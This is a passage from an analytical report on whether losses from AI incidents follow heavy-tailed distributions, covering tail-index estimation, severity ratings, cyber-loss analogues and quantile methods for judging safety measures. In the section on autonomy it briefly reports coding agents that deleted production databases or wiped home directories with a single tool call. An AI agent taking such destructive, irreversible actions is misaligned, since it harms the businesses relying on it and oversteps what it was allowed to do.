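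Electrical blackouts are a useful comparison because their record is about as long as the one we might hope to have for AI incidents in a few years. Clauset and colleagues analysed 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. They estimated the threshold at 230,000 customers, give or take 90,000, which left only 59 blackouts for estimating the tail. The tail index was 1.3 with a standard error of about 0.3, so even this much data could not rule out an infinite mean.

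### Power law or lognormal?

A fitted α is meaningful only if a power law describes the tail. To check this, Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, refit each one and measure its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the new fit. If no more than 10% of the artificial datasets fit worse than the real one, they reject the power law. Otherwise it remains plausible, which is a weak conclusion for a small dataset, because with 100 or fewer values their test typically failed to reject the power law even when the values came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

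The second step compares the power law directly with an alternative. For each loss, one takes the probability density p₁ under the fitted power law and p₂ under the fitted alternative, and adds up

R = Σ ln[p₁(xᵢ)/p₂(xᵢ)]

A positive R favours the power law, and a negative R favours the alternative. R also varies by chance, so a further test checks whether it is far enough from zero to trust its sign. For the five losses, comparing the power law with the exponential gives an R of about 1.0, which means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the power law. This ratio is too small to rule out even the exponential, which has the lightest tail of the usual candidates.

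Telling a power law from a lognormal is much harder. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, from the sizes of wars to the sales of books. The power law was plausible for 17 of them, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. Blackouts were typical in that the power law was plausible but the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) adds that the stretched exponential, whose tail lies between the exponential and the power law, can also look like a power law over part of its range.

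The amount of data needed depends on which distribution is true. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2012) reports simulations in which about 200 observations or fewer were enough to reject a power law when the data were really lognormal, but about 20,000 were needed to favour a true power law reliably. These figures are for one pair of distributions and for data grouped into ranges, but they suggest that a few hundred AI losses might be enough to rule out a power law but would be far too few to confirm one.

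The choice between the two distributions matters because their forecasts can differ enormously beyond the largest recorded loss. For example, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that the death tolls of major epidemics have such a heavy tail that their mean looks infinite. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fitted the same data with a power law with α = 0.344 above about 33,000 deaths, and with a lognormal with σ = 3.58 above 1,000 deaths. The two curves were very close, but the power law has an infinite mean, while the lognormal has a mean of more than 20 million deaths.

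The comment also criticises two popular checks for heavy tails. One plots the average excess over a threshold against the threshold, and the line should keep rising if the tail is heavy. The other divides the largest value by the sum of all values. If the mean is finite, this ratio falls to zero as the record grows, but for a lognormal with a large σ it falls so slowly that even a long record can make the mean look infinite. The ratio is 65% in the five-loss example, but this is weak evidence about whether the mean is finite.

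For AI incidents, the choice between a power law and a lognormal probably has to rest partly on an argument about how the losses arise. If one faulty model can harm any number of users at once, losses may have no natural scale below the size of the user base, which would be a reason to take the power law seriously. A good fit to 50 losses is only slightly stronger evidence than such an argument.

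### Fitting a tail to ratings

Most incident databases have ratings rather than amounts. Virkar and Clauset show that one can still fit a tail if every level has numerical bounds, except that the top level may be open-ended. Under a power law that starts at b_min, the probability that a loss falls between two bounds b₁ and b₂ is

(b_min/b₁)^α − (b_min/b₂)^α

and the analyst chooses the α that makes the observed counts most probable. The fit must span at least two levels.

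The estimate is easy to calculate by hand when each bound is ten times the one below. Suppose raters place 88 incidents between $1 million and $10 million, ten between $10 million and $100 million, and two above $100 million. Every loss that reaches one bound has a probability of 10^(−α) of reaching the next. Of the 100 losses above $1 million, 12 reached $10 million, and two of those reached $100 million. Losses therefore reached the next bound in 14 of 112 cases, or 12.5%, so α̂ = −log₁₀(0.125), which is about 0.90. The 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.1.

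Sorting losses into broad levels discards information about their size. Virkar and Clauset calculate that levels with tenfold steps can require nearly eight times as many observations as levels with twofold steps for the same precision. That figure applies to tail indices above 2, but for a tail index α of 1 their formula gives a factor of only about 1.5, because very heavy-tailed losses still spread over many levels.

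More seriously, grouping data into broad levels can hide evidence against the power law. Clauset and colleagues estimated a tail index of 0.64 from the raw intensities of 19,302 Californian earthquakes and rejected the power law. When Virkar and Clauset later grouped the same earthquakes into tenfold ranges, the estimate rose to 0.82 and the test no longer rejected the power law. None of the 12 datasets in their paper strongly supported the power law.

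If the levels have no numerical bounds, no method can recover α. Suppose 10% of the incidents rated 3 or higher are rated 4 or higher. If the minimum loss for a 4 is ten times the minimum for a 3, α is 1. If it is twice the minimum for a 3, α is 3.3, and if it is a hundred times, α is 0.5. The ratings alone fit all three values equally well. They can still be used to compare shares, such as whether the proportion of incidents rated 4 or higher rose between two years, and to rank incidents within the same category of harm, but only if the raters applied the scale in the same way throughout.

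A database could easily fix this by attaching dollar ranges to its levels for financial loss and numerical ranges to its levels for injuries and deaths. An equivalent for violations of privacy or other rights is harder to find, because the number of people affected can be counted but doesn't measure how badly each person was harmed.

### No real loss is infinite

One objection to estimates of α below 1, which imply an infinite mean, is that real losses have a ceiling, so the formula is wrong.

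Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, accept that there is a ceiling but deny that it makes the tail harmless. If the ceiling is far above every recorded loss, the data behave as though it weren't there. Their solution is to estimate the tail and the ceiling's effect separately. With L as the lowest loss in the analysis and H as the ceiling, they transform each loss Y into

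φ(Y) = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

The transformation barely changes losses far below H. With L = $10 million and H = $1 trillion, a $160 million loss becomes $160.01 million. But a $900 billion loss becomes about $2.3 trillion, and a loss equal to H becomes infinite. Because the transformed losses have no upper limit, the analyst can fit their tail with extreme value theory, then reverse the transformation to calculate the mean of the original losses, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean. They prefer a smooth transformation to the simpler option of cutting the power law off at H because it allows the use of extreme value theory.

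Applying this to the five losses with α = 0.92 gives an estimated mean, for losses above $10 million, of about $140 million if the ceiling is $100 billion and about $320 million if it is $100 trillion. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore only slightly more than doubles the mean. Both estimates are well above the $49 million average of the five recorded losses. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found a similar gap in data on wars, where the shadow mean of casualties was almost three times the recorded mean at the lower thresholds.

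I think this is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't rescue the estimate from a lack of data.

With α = 0.5, which is well within the interval for the five losses, the same two ceilings give means of about $1.8 billion and $56 billion. With α = 1.5, the mean is about $30 million and the ceiling barely changes it. Uncertainty about α therefore matters far more than uncertainty about the ceiling, unless α is very low.

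### How the estimator changes an insurance premium

Statisticians have proposed more than 100 estimators of the tail index, α, and the choice among them can change the result. When Peters and colleagues applied several to the same cyber losses, six of them gave values of α between 0.11 and 0.28 for the 1,027 losses in finance and insurance.

These values are too low to be believable as tail indices. They are so low because Peters and colleagues fitted the power law to every loss, down to the smallest, which was $10 in this sector. With the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.1068, about 14% of losses would exceed $1 billion, or more than 140 of the 1,027, but the largest loss on record was $460 million. The comparison still shows that the methods disagree, but we learn more from it about the danger of a low threshold than about the tail of cyber losses.

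Their second comparison deals with the largest reported losses, which are often rounded and may never be paid in full. A trimmed Hill estimator ignores the exact sizes of a chosen number of the largest losses but still counts them as larger than the rest. In the five-loss example, deleting the $160 million loss raises α̂ from 0.92 to 1.5, while trimming it raises α̂ only to 0.99, because the formula still counts a fifth loss of at least $40 million.

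Peters and colleagues then calculated the highest premium that a risk-averse company worth $1 billion would pay for a policy that pays up to 10% of its wealth for each loss. They simulated the losses a million times for each setting of the estimator. Trimming lowered the premium by up to 86% in finance and insurance and by up to 93% in administrative services, compared with the untrimmed estimates. In information, professional services and public administration, the largest reductions were between 99.3% and 99.6%.

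In finance and administrative services, trimming also brought ξ below 1. A power law with ξ between 0 and 1 has a finite mean but is still heavy-tailed by the usual definition, although Peters and colleagues say the tail changed from heavy to light. In the other three sectors, the estimated tails stayed heavy and the estimates kept changing with the number of losses trimmed, so there was no obvious point at which to stop trimming.

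The reductions are maximums over many settings, and a typical analyst might see a smaller difference. But a 99.3% reduction means that one defensible-looking method gives a premium more than 140 times as high as another. Which premium is closer to the truth depends largely on whether the biggest entries are real losses or claims that nobody will ever pay. Trimming real losses discards the most informative ones in the record, while keeping claims that will never be paid makes the cover far too expensive. Checking what was actually paid in the ten largest cases would probably improve the premium estimate more than trying another estimator.

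## Do losses from AI incidents have a heavy tail?

Nobody seems to have published a tail index for losses from AI incidents. Insurance claims would be the natural source, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that no history of closed claims for AI agents exists yet. To study how insurers might price cover for such agents, Xu and colleagues simulated a portfolio. They took the scale of losses from 31 public cases and used a formula for mean severity that matches a lognormal distribution, so the tail in their simulation is an assumption. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they concede that this does not confirm the size of the losses.

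That leaves severity ratings, a handful of known losses, data on cyber losses and some theoretical arguments.

### What the severity ratings can show

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 in ten categories of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm the rater inferred from the description.

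Their first measure is a score called AIH. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, designed it for severity labels that have an order but no amounts. A category scores higher when more of its incidents have high ratings. On the tracker's six-level scale, the score seems to reduce to

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

so the 0.306 for direct financial harm corresponds to an average rating of about 1.3. Malicious content has the highest direct score, at 0.359, or an average of about 1.7.

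An average rating contains little information about the tail. Suppose one category has 95 incidents rated 1 and five rated 5, while another has 90 rated 1 and ten rated 3. Both average 1.2 and get the same AIH, although only the first has any incidents at the top of the scale.

The rankings also differ between databases. When Vei and colleagues applied AIH to incidents from the AIAAIC collection, political and physical harms ranked highest, and still did when they changed the order of the severity levels or added noise to the annotations. In the MIT data, physical harm ranks only seventh of ten for direct harm. The two collections use different categories and annotators, so the results don't contradict each other, but a ranking from one may not hold in the other.

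Giudici and colleagues' main measure is a Gini index that combines the ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. An ordinary Lorenz curve shows what share of a total belongs to the smallest 10%, 20% and so on of the cases. A Lorenz zonoid is the region between that curve and its mirror image, and it can be extended to several variables. For each category of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five positive ratings, separately for the three types of rating. They built the zonoid from these counts and calculated two Gini indices, one from the distances between the rows of counts and one from a volume.

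Environmental harm has the highest distance-based index (0.461), followed by infrastructure (0.459) and property (0.450), and malicious content has the lowest (0.359). The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five ratings, so the high value for environmental harm isn't evidence that environmental losses have the heaviest tail. If every incident had a rating of 1 for all three types of harm, the index would be 0.8/√3, or 0.462. Environmental harm is close to that value because nearly all of its ratings are equally low.

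The volume-based index ranks the ten categories in the exact reverse order of their AIH scores for direct harm. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity. They still suggest that it could help set priorities for reducing harm, which is hard to justify when the categories with the lowest average ratings have the highest index values.

Even a Gini coefficient for dollar losses would not be a tail index. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the coefficient is

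G = 1 / (2α − 1)

which gives 0.67 when α = 1.25. A lognormal distribution with σ = 1.37 has the same coefficient, but its variance is finite, and the worst 1% of its incidents account for 17% of the expected loss rather than 40%. The Gini coefficient summarises the whole distribution, while α describes only how fast the far tail falls.

The counts behind these indices can't supply α either. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5, so at most 332 have a rating of 2 or higher. If all 332 do, and losses follow a power law from level 2 upwards, a rough estimate is

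α = log(332/10) / log(r)

where r is the smallest loss at level 5 divided by the smallest loss at level 2. This gives an α of about 0.5 if each level starts at ten times the loss of the one below, 1.1 if it starts at three times, and 1.7 if it starts at twice. Giudici and colleagues give no dollar amounts for the levels, so there is no way to choose between these values.

### The largest known losses

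The table lists the largest monetary losses among well-known AI cases, with Air Canada for comparison. The amounts come mainly from news and industry reports rather than court files or company accounts, so they are provisional.

| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright cases over the training of AI models | Billions of dollars | Varies by case |
| Wolf River Electric's suit against Google | At least $110 million | Claimed |
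| Deepfake fraud against Arup | £20 million | Lost |
| Wrongful-death suits involving AI | Possibly millions or tens of millions of dollars each | Forecast of settlements |
| Air Canada's invented refund policy | One fare discount | Awarded |

The figures for the copyright cases and the wrongful-death suits come from Trout and colleagues, who mention the copyright cases only in a footnote.

The ranking depends heavily on what counts as an AI loss. The copyright cases rank first under the broad definition, which includes harm from developing a system as well as from using it. If we count only harm from what a system does or produces, Wolf River's claim ranks first. If we also require that someone has already lost the money, the Arup fraud ranks first, though a strict analyst might exclude it because criminals used the AI as a tool. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was not an AI incident, but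 it would rank above all of these if we counted every large software failure. Trout and colleagues cite US losses from it in the tens of billions of dollars.

Fitting a tail to this list would be a mistake, because the cases became well known partly for their size and arose in very different ways. But the list does allow a crude check on the exponential distribution. In a sample of 1,498 exponential losses, the largest is on average about 7.9 times the mean. If the £20 million Arup loss were the largest in a record that size, exponential losses would have a mean of about £2.5 million and a median of about £1.8 million. That seems far too high for a typical incident, since more than three-quarters of those in the tracker are rated only 1 for direct financial harm.

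So a single exponential distribution describes AI losses poorly. However, a mixture of exponentials could produce the same pattern without a heavy tail. For example, losses from chatbot errors might be exponential with a mean of £1,000, and losses from corporate frauds exponential with a mean of £5 million. The combined distribution would be very skewed, but its far tail would still fall exponentially, at the same rate as the fraud losses.

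### Are the largest losses growing?

Trout and colleagues find that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, and argue that the largest possible single loss is rising. They cite the Air Canada and Wolf River cases, and wrongful-death suits in which the victims are young and the defendants rich. They add that AI capabilities are improving faster than reliability.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers, although the list also includes academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both claims suit the commercial interests of firms that sell insurance, because a falling rate of incidents makes AI agents look insurable and larger losses give customers a reason to buy cover. The claims may still be true, but this interest is a reason to want better evidence than selected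 examples.

The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution of losses doesn't change. Under a power law, the typical largest loss among n incidents grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). Trout and colleagues' incident index nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and with α = 1.25, a fourfold increase in incidents would roughly triple the largest loss. The jump from a fare refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than that, but the refund almost certainly wasn't the largest AI loss of 2022.

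Trout and colleagues write that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the largest risks. They do not claim to have measured such a tail.

### What cyber losses suggest

Cyber losses are the nearest analogue with a long record to AI incident losses. Both involve software that many organisations share, and some AI incidents are cyberattacks.

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) uses three databases of incidents since 2001. The commercial Advisen database provided 111,253 incidents, but only 5,789 had a usable financial loss. The SAS database of operational losses provided 2,123 cyber events, all with losses above $100,000. The third database, from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), covers data breaches and gives the number of records affected rather than the financial loss.

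Eling and colleagues estimated α with the Hill estimator and by regressing the logarithm of each loss's rank on the logarithm of its size. They preferred the regression because it was less biased in their simulations. The table shows the regression estimates, with the threshold chosen by one of their two automatic methods.

| Database and measure | Type of incident | Number in the tail | α | 95% interval |
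|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, money | Malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, money | Negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, money | Malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, money | Negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| PRC, records | Malicious | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| PRC, records | Negligent | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

They conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean and variance in most cases. If the tail is a power law, the table supports the infinite variance well, because every interval lies below 2. For monetary losses, the evidence for an infinite mean is weaker, since three of the four intervals include values above 1. It is much stronger for the number of records breached, but a breach of a billion records doesn't necessarily cost a thousand times as much as a breach of a million.

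Other researchers have found lighter tails. Eling and colleagues' literature review cites a 2021 study by Woods and co-authors in which the best fit was a gamma distribution, which is very skewed but not heavy-tailed. Peters and colleagues' trimmed estimates also implied a finite mean in two of their five sectors. Most of the literature still favours heavy-tailed, or at least highly skewed, models.

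Losses can have a heavy tail without getting larger over time. Eling and colleagues compared the whole distribution of losses from year to year and found no general shift towards larger ones. Losses from malicious incidents shifted upwards in Advisen after 2018 but showed no change in SAS after 2003, and losses from negligence shifted downwards. One reason for the lack of a general shift is that small incidents became more common.

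The number of malicious incidents in Advisen, corrected for late reports, grew exponentially. If the number of incidents doubles and each incident's chance of causing a loss above $10 million stays the same, the number of such losses doubles too. AI incidents could follow the same pattern, with more very large losses every year and no change in α.

The evidence on trends is inconsistent, however. One study in the same review found rapid growth in cyber severity after 2014, another found growth only for hacking, and a third found no increase in the size of data breaches between 2005 and 2015. Eling and colleagues write in their introduction that the tail of malicious incidents is getting heavier, but in their results the tail of malicious financial losses becomes slightly lighter.

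This probably applies to some kinds of AI incident more than others. An AI agent that can change a company's databases can cause much the same losses as a hacked employee account, but a chatbot that gives one customer wrong advice cannot.

### Shared models that fail together

According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one of these models could therefore harm thousands of businesses at once, and they say this creates "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions".

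Xu and colleagues show mathematically why such failures are a problem for insurers. Suppose that a common failure occurs in a given year with probability q. Each customer's expected loss is E_sys in a year with the failure and E_id in a year without it. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q) × (E_sys − E_id)²

and does not fall to zero, as it would if the losses were independent. With q = 1%, E_id = $1,000 and E_sys = $100,000, the expected loss per customer is $1,990 and the standard deviation of the average is about $9,850, no matter how many customers the insurer adds.

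This is a good argument that losses can be very large, but it doesn't establish a heavy tail. In the example, the average loss in a large portfolio is close to either $1,000 or $100,000, and never much larger. A power law would require the number of customers affected by a shared fault to vary widely, with one fault affecting ten customers, another ten thousand and a third ten million. If each affected customer lost about the same amount, the total loss would have the same α as the number of customers affected.

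Such variation is plausible, since some faults might appear only with one tool or one unusual setting, while others would affect every user of a model. But nobody seems to have measured how the reach of AI faults is distributed. Reach is also limited in a market with three dominant providers, because a fault in one provider's model cannot directly affect more customers than that provider has. This concentration makes losses above, say, $1 billion more plausible, whether or not the tail below that level follows a power law.

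The argument also depends on counting a common failure as one incident, rather than as a separate incident for each customer.

### Autonomy and harm that compounds

Greater AI autonomy might make the tail heavier because people take longer to notice mistakes. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete without human intervention is doubling roughly every four months. Whether longer unattended periods produce a heavy tail depends on how the harm grows before someone notices the mistake.

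Suppose that someone discovers and stops a fault at a constant rate d, so the chance that it lasts longer than t is e^(−dt). If the fault causes c dollars of damage per hour, then

P(X > x) = e^(−dx/c)

which is an exponential distribution. Halving the discovery rate doubles the average loss but does not create a heavy tail.

If the damage compounds, the result is very different. With an initial loss of x₀ that grows at rate g until someone stops it, X = x₀e^(gT), where T is how long the fault lasts. This gives

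P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^(d/g)

which is a power law with α = d/g. Suppose that the damage doubles every hour. If people take an hour on average to discover the fault, α is 1.44, but if they take two hours, α is 0.72 and the mean is infinite until the damage reaches some limit. A modest change in supervision could therefore move the tail across the most important boundary.

Some failures of AI agents might compound in this way. Trout and colleagues list cascading failures and feedback loops among the risks when many agents interact, and malicious code that copies itself would be another case. But their example of a multi-agent failure is an experiment in which two agents reinforced each other's confidence without causing a large financial loss.

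The better-known agent failures, by contrast, do their damage almost immediately. Xu and colleagues describe coding agents that deleted production databases or wiped home directories through a single tool call. The size of such a loss depends mainly on the value of what the agent could reach. In the paper's simulation, customers' exposed assets average $2,000 for an agent with mostly read-only tasks and $250,000 for one in financial operations. If the assets within reach of real agents vary over many more orders of magnitude, losses could have a heavy tail without any compounding. But serious failures would also have to occur where the most valuable assets are, and companies have the most reason to restrict agents there.

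### The threshold-crossing theorem

A more abstract argument is that AI systems have critical thresholds, and that crossing one produces extreme losses. Perrier models this with a randomly varying control parameter s, which might represent computing power, autonomy or the intensity of an attack. Below a critical value s_c, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, causing a loss Y.

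The theorem assumes that, for large losses y,

P(Y > y) = P(s ≥ s_c + η(y))

where η(y) is a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. It concludes that estimating the chance of an extreme loss is practically the same as estimating the chance of crossing the threshold. It adds that the tail is approximately Pareto if the size of the jump follows a power of the distance from s_c.

The assumption that the margin η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows cannot be right if losses are finite. The right-hand side would approach the probability of crossing the threshold, which Perrier takes to be greater than zero, but the left-hand side, the chance of a loss above y, has to fall to zero. The assumption also contradicts the proof, where Perrier derives a margin proportional to y^(1/k), which grows with y, for losses that grow in proportion to (s − s_c)^k.

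With this growing margin, the equation makes sense, but the tail then depends on how s varies:

- If s has an upper limit, so does the loss.
- If the excess of s over s_c is exponential, the loss has a heavy tail when k is above 1, but all of its moments are finite.
- If s has a power-law tail with index γ, the loss has one with α = γ/k.

In Perrier's working example, the system's new state grows with the square root of s − s_c. If the loss is the square of that state, then k = 1 and the loss has the same kind of tail as s. The loss therefore follows a power law only if s does, and the model doesn't explain why s would.

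A different version, in which the loss is greatest just past the threshold and falls with distance as C(s − s_c)^(−k), would explain a heavy tail. A loss above y then requires s to land in a band of width (C/y)^(1/k) next to the threshold. For almost any smooth distribution of s, the probability of this is proportional to the band's width, so the loss follows a power law with α = 1/k. Perrier considers jumps that become infinite at the threshold, but the theorem uses the probability of landing beyond the band rather than inside it. It is also hard to see why an AI system would do the most damage when it has only just become unsafe.

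Perrier calls this a toy model and says it is an open question what the control parameter would be in a real AI system. Until someone identifies such a parameter and measures how losses change with it, the theorem adds very little to the case for a heavy tail.

### Limits on losses, and a thin record

The strongest reason to doubt a heavy tail is that organisations can limit what an AI system can damage. An agent with a spending limit of $10,000 and no other access cannot directly lose more than that. If most companies set strict limits, the distribution of losses from individual agents might end well below millions of dollars.

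Such limits do less to contain shared failures. If 100,000 agents run on the same model and a fault makes each spend its full $10,000 limit, the total is $1 billion. Limits also differ between companies, so one careful company's losses could have a light tail even if losses across the whole economy have a heavy one.

Hindustan Times notes that the biggest AI developers can afford many liabilities, but that an incident with widespread economic or human harm could exceed their financial buffers. Bankruptcy would cap the payments to victims and the amounts in settlement records, but the harm could be much larger.

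AI losses could have a heavy tail even though we have not yet seen a catastrophe, because a short record can easily miss the largest losses, even when the mean is infinite. If α is 1, a record of 100 losses above $1 million has about a 90% chance of containing none above $1 billion.

The record of AI incidents contains less evidence about serious harm than the number of incidents suggests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes a severity analysis of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, of which 96% were rated negligible or minor. Only three were more serious. According to the paper, weighting incidents by severity therefore adds little to a simple count.

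Recent losses may also be missing from the record. In Eling and colleagues' cyber data, incidents took an average of 182 days to be discovered and another 836 to enter the Advisen database. The second delay was unusually long because Advisen added many old incidents in bulk. But if AI incidents typically take even a year to be recorded, the record will understate losses from the newest and most capable systems.

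### How strong is the case?

A small share of AI incidents very likely causes most of the total financial losses. The few known losses differ too much in size for any other pattern to be plausible.

AI incident losses probably have a heavy tail, meaning one that falls more slowly than any exponential, but this has not been proven. The case is strongest for AI agents with access to valuable systems and for faults in widely used models, where evidence from cyber incidents is most relevant and a single failure can spread. It is weakest for isolated chatbot errors, since each usually affects one person or one transaction.

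It is still unclear whether the tail is a power law with an infinite mean. For now, the estimates of α for financial losses from cyber incidents, which range from 0.64 to 1.15, are probably the best starting point for AI agents. Analysts should allow for values well outside that range and check whether their conclusions also hold under a lognormal tail.

The claim that the tail is getting heavier has the least support. The largest known losses have grown, but so have the number of incidents and the attention they receive, and either could explain the larger losses even if α stayed constant.

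## How do quantile methods show which losses a safety measure reduces?

Quantile methods compare losses with and without a safety measure at several points of the distribution, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th. An analyst can use them to check whether the measure reduces the largest losses without first deciding whether the tail is a power law or a lognormal.

### What counts and averages hide

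In a made-up example, an AI system has 1,000 incidents of three sizes per million tasks, and a new safety measure prevents most of the small ones.

| Loss per incident | Incidents before | Share prevented | Incidents after | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | 80% | 180 | $0.9m | $0.2m |
| $100,000 | 90 | 40% | 54 | $9.0m | $5.4m |
| $10m | 10 | 0% | 10 | $100.0m | $100.0m |
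| All | 1,000 | 76% | 244 | $109.9m | $105.6m |

The number of incidents falls by 76%, but the total loss falls by 4%. If a company published only the first figure, it would mislead nearly all readers about how much the measure reduces losses, even though the figure is accurate.

The total loss (or the average per task, which is the total divided by a million) is a better summary, but it can also hide changes. A different safety measure might prevent one of the ten $10 million incidents but double the number of $100,000 incidents. That would remove $10 million in losses and add $9 million, so the total would fall by less than 1% even though both changes are large.

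The total also varies a lot by chance. If the $10 million incidents happen independently, their number per million tasks has a standard deviation of about three. That is more than $30 million in losses, while the measure in the table saves only $4.3 million.

### The quantile effect, and a trap

The quantile effect is the difference a safety measure makes to a given quantile of the loss distribution. If Q₀(τ) is the quantile at level τ without the measure and Q₁(τ) is the quantile with it, then

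quantile effect at τ = Q₁(τ) − Q₀(τ)

At τ = 0.95, for example, the quantile treatment effect is the change in the 95th percentile of losses, and a negative value means a smaller loss. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) contrasts this with the traditional model, in which a treatment changes every outcome by the same amount. Under that model, the average effect would be enough. There is little reason to expect safety measures to fit it, since a filter that catches routine errors may do nothing about a rare and complicated failure.

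The answer depends on what one takes the quantiles of. Comparing quantiles of loss per incident before and after the measure is badly misleading in the example, although it is the obvious approach because incident databases have one entry per incident. Before the measure, 90% of incidents cost $1,000 and the next 9% cost $100,000, so the 97th percentile is $100,000. Afterwards, 244 incidents remain and the ten largest make up 4.1% of them, so the 97th percentile is $10 million. The quantile effect is an increase of $9.9 million, although no kind of incident became more frequent or more expensive.

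The percentile rose only because the small incidents are gone. For the same reason, an exceedance probability can rise after a safeguard succeeds, and the average loss per incident rose from about $110,000 to $433,000.

A change that makes a system worse can also lower the quantiles of loss per incident, which makes the system look safer. If an update caused 9,000 additional incidents of $1,000 each and changed nothing else, 99% of incidents would then cost $1,000, and the 97th percentile would fall from $100,000 to $1,000.

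One solution is to fix the loss thresholds in dollars and compare exceedance rates, which count incidents per unit of exposure:

| Incidents per million tasks with a loss | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $0 | 1,000 | 244 | −76% |
| Above $1,000 | 100 | 64 | −36% |
| Above $100,000 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The benefit shrinks as losses grow and disappears for the largest ones. This table is probably the best single summary of the example, and it requires only counts of tasks and of incidents in each size range.

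The other solution is to keep the percentiles but calculate them over deployments, including those that lost nothing. Suppose that the million tasks come from 1,000 deployments with 1,000 tasks each, and that incidents occur independently. The percentiles of the total loss per deployment are then:

| Percentile | Before | After | Quantile effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |
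| 50th | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | −100% |
| 75th | $2,000 | $0 | −$2,000 | −100% |
| 90th | $4,000 | $1,000 | −$3,000 | −75% |
| 95th | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 | −1% |
| 99th | $301,000 | $201,000 | −$100,000 | −33% |
| 99.5th | $10,001,000 | $10,000,000 | −$1,000 | −0.01% |

None of the percentiles rises now, because a prevented incident stays in the data as a smaller loss or a zero.

However, the choice of unit affects the result. Only about 1% of these deployments suffer a $10 million loss, so an analyst who stopped at the 99th percentile would see a reduction of a third and miss the largest losses. If each deployment handled 10,000 tasks instead, nearly 10% of them would suffer such a loss, and the 95th percentile would be about $10 million both before and after the safety measure. It therefore helps to choose a unit large enough, or a period long enough, that the losses of interest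 fall within the percentiles the data can support, because estimating percentiles beyond the data requires further assumptions.

### How quantile regression finds a quantile

If deployments get the safety measure at random, the analyst can compare percentiles of the losses in each group. But companies usually decide for themselves whether to adopt a measure, and those that do may be larger or use riskier systems. To account for these differences, the analyst needs a regression that predicts a quantile of the loss instead of its average. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) introduced the standard method.

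Ordinary regression chooses the prediction with the smallest sum of squared errors, which gives an average. Quantile regression uses a different penalty, known as the check loss or pinball loss. If u is the actual loss minus the predicted loss, the penalty is

ρ_τ(u) = τ × u when u is zero or positive, and (1 − τ) × |u| when u is negative

For the 75th percentile, τ = 0.75, so a prediction that is $1 too low gets a penalty of 0.75 and one that is $1 too high gets a penalty of 0.25. The prediction with the smallest total penalty therefore has about three-quarters of the losses below it.

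Suppose five deployments lost $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and we want the number that minimises the total penalty at τ = 0.75.

| Prediction | Penalty for losses below it | Penalty for losses above it | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $250 | $81,000 | $81,250 |
| $4,000 | $1,250 | $76,500 | $77,750 |
| $10,000 | $5,750 | $67,500 | $73,250 |
| $100,000 | $95,750 | $0 | $95,750 |

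The best prediction is $10,000, where the total penalty is lowest. Between $4,000 and $10,000, three losses lie below the prediction and two lie above it, so raising it by $1 adds 3 × $0.25 = $0.75 to the penalty and removes 2 × $0.75 = $1.50. Above $10,000, four losses lie below and one above, so raising it by another dollar adds $1.00 and removes only $0.75. $10,000 is also the 75th percentile, usually defined as the smallest value with at least 75% of the losses at or below it (Arellano 2009, *Quantile methods*).

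Quantile regression replaces the single number with a formula, such as

predicted quantile = a + b × (1 if the deployment has the measure, 0 if not) + effects of other characteristics

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the total penalty. The coefficient b is the estimated quantile effect. Without other characteristics in the formula, as Koenker notes, the problem splits into two and gives the ordinary quantile of each group. The analyst repeats the regression for each percentile of interest.

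In the example, the answer would still be $10,000 if the largest loss were $100 million instead of $100,000. This helps when the largest amounts are uncertain, as with pending lawsuits. But it also means the effect at the 75th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst losses are. Similarly, the effect at the 99th percentile doesn't show how large the losses beyond it are.

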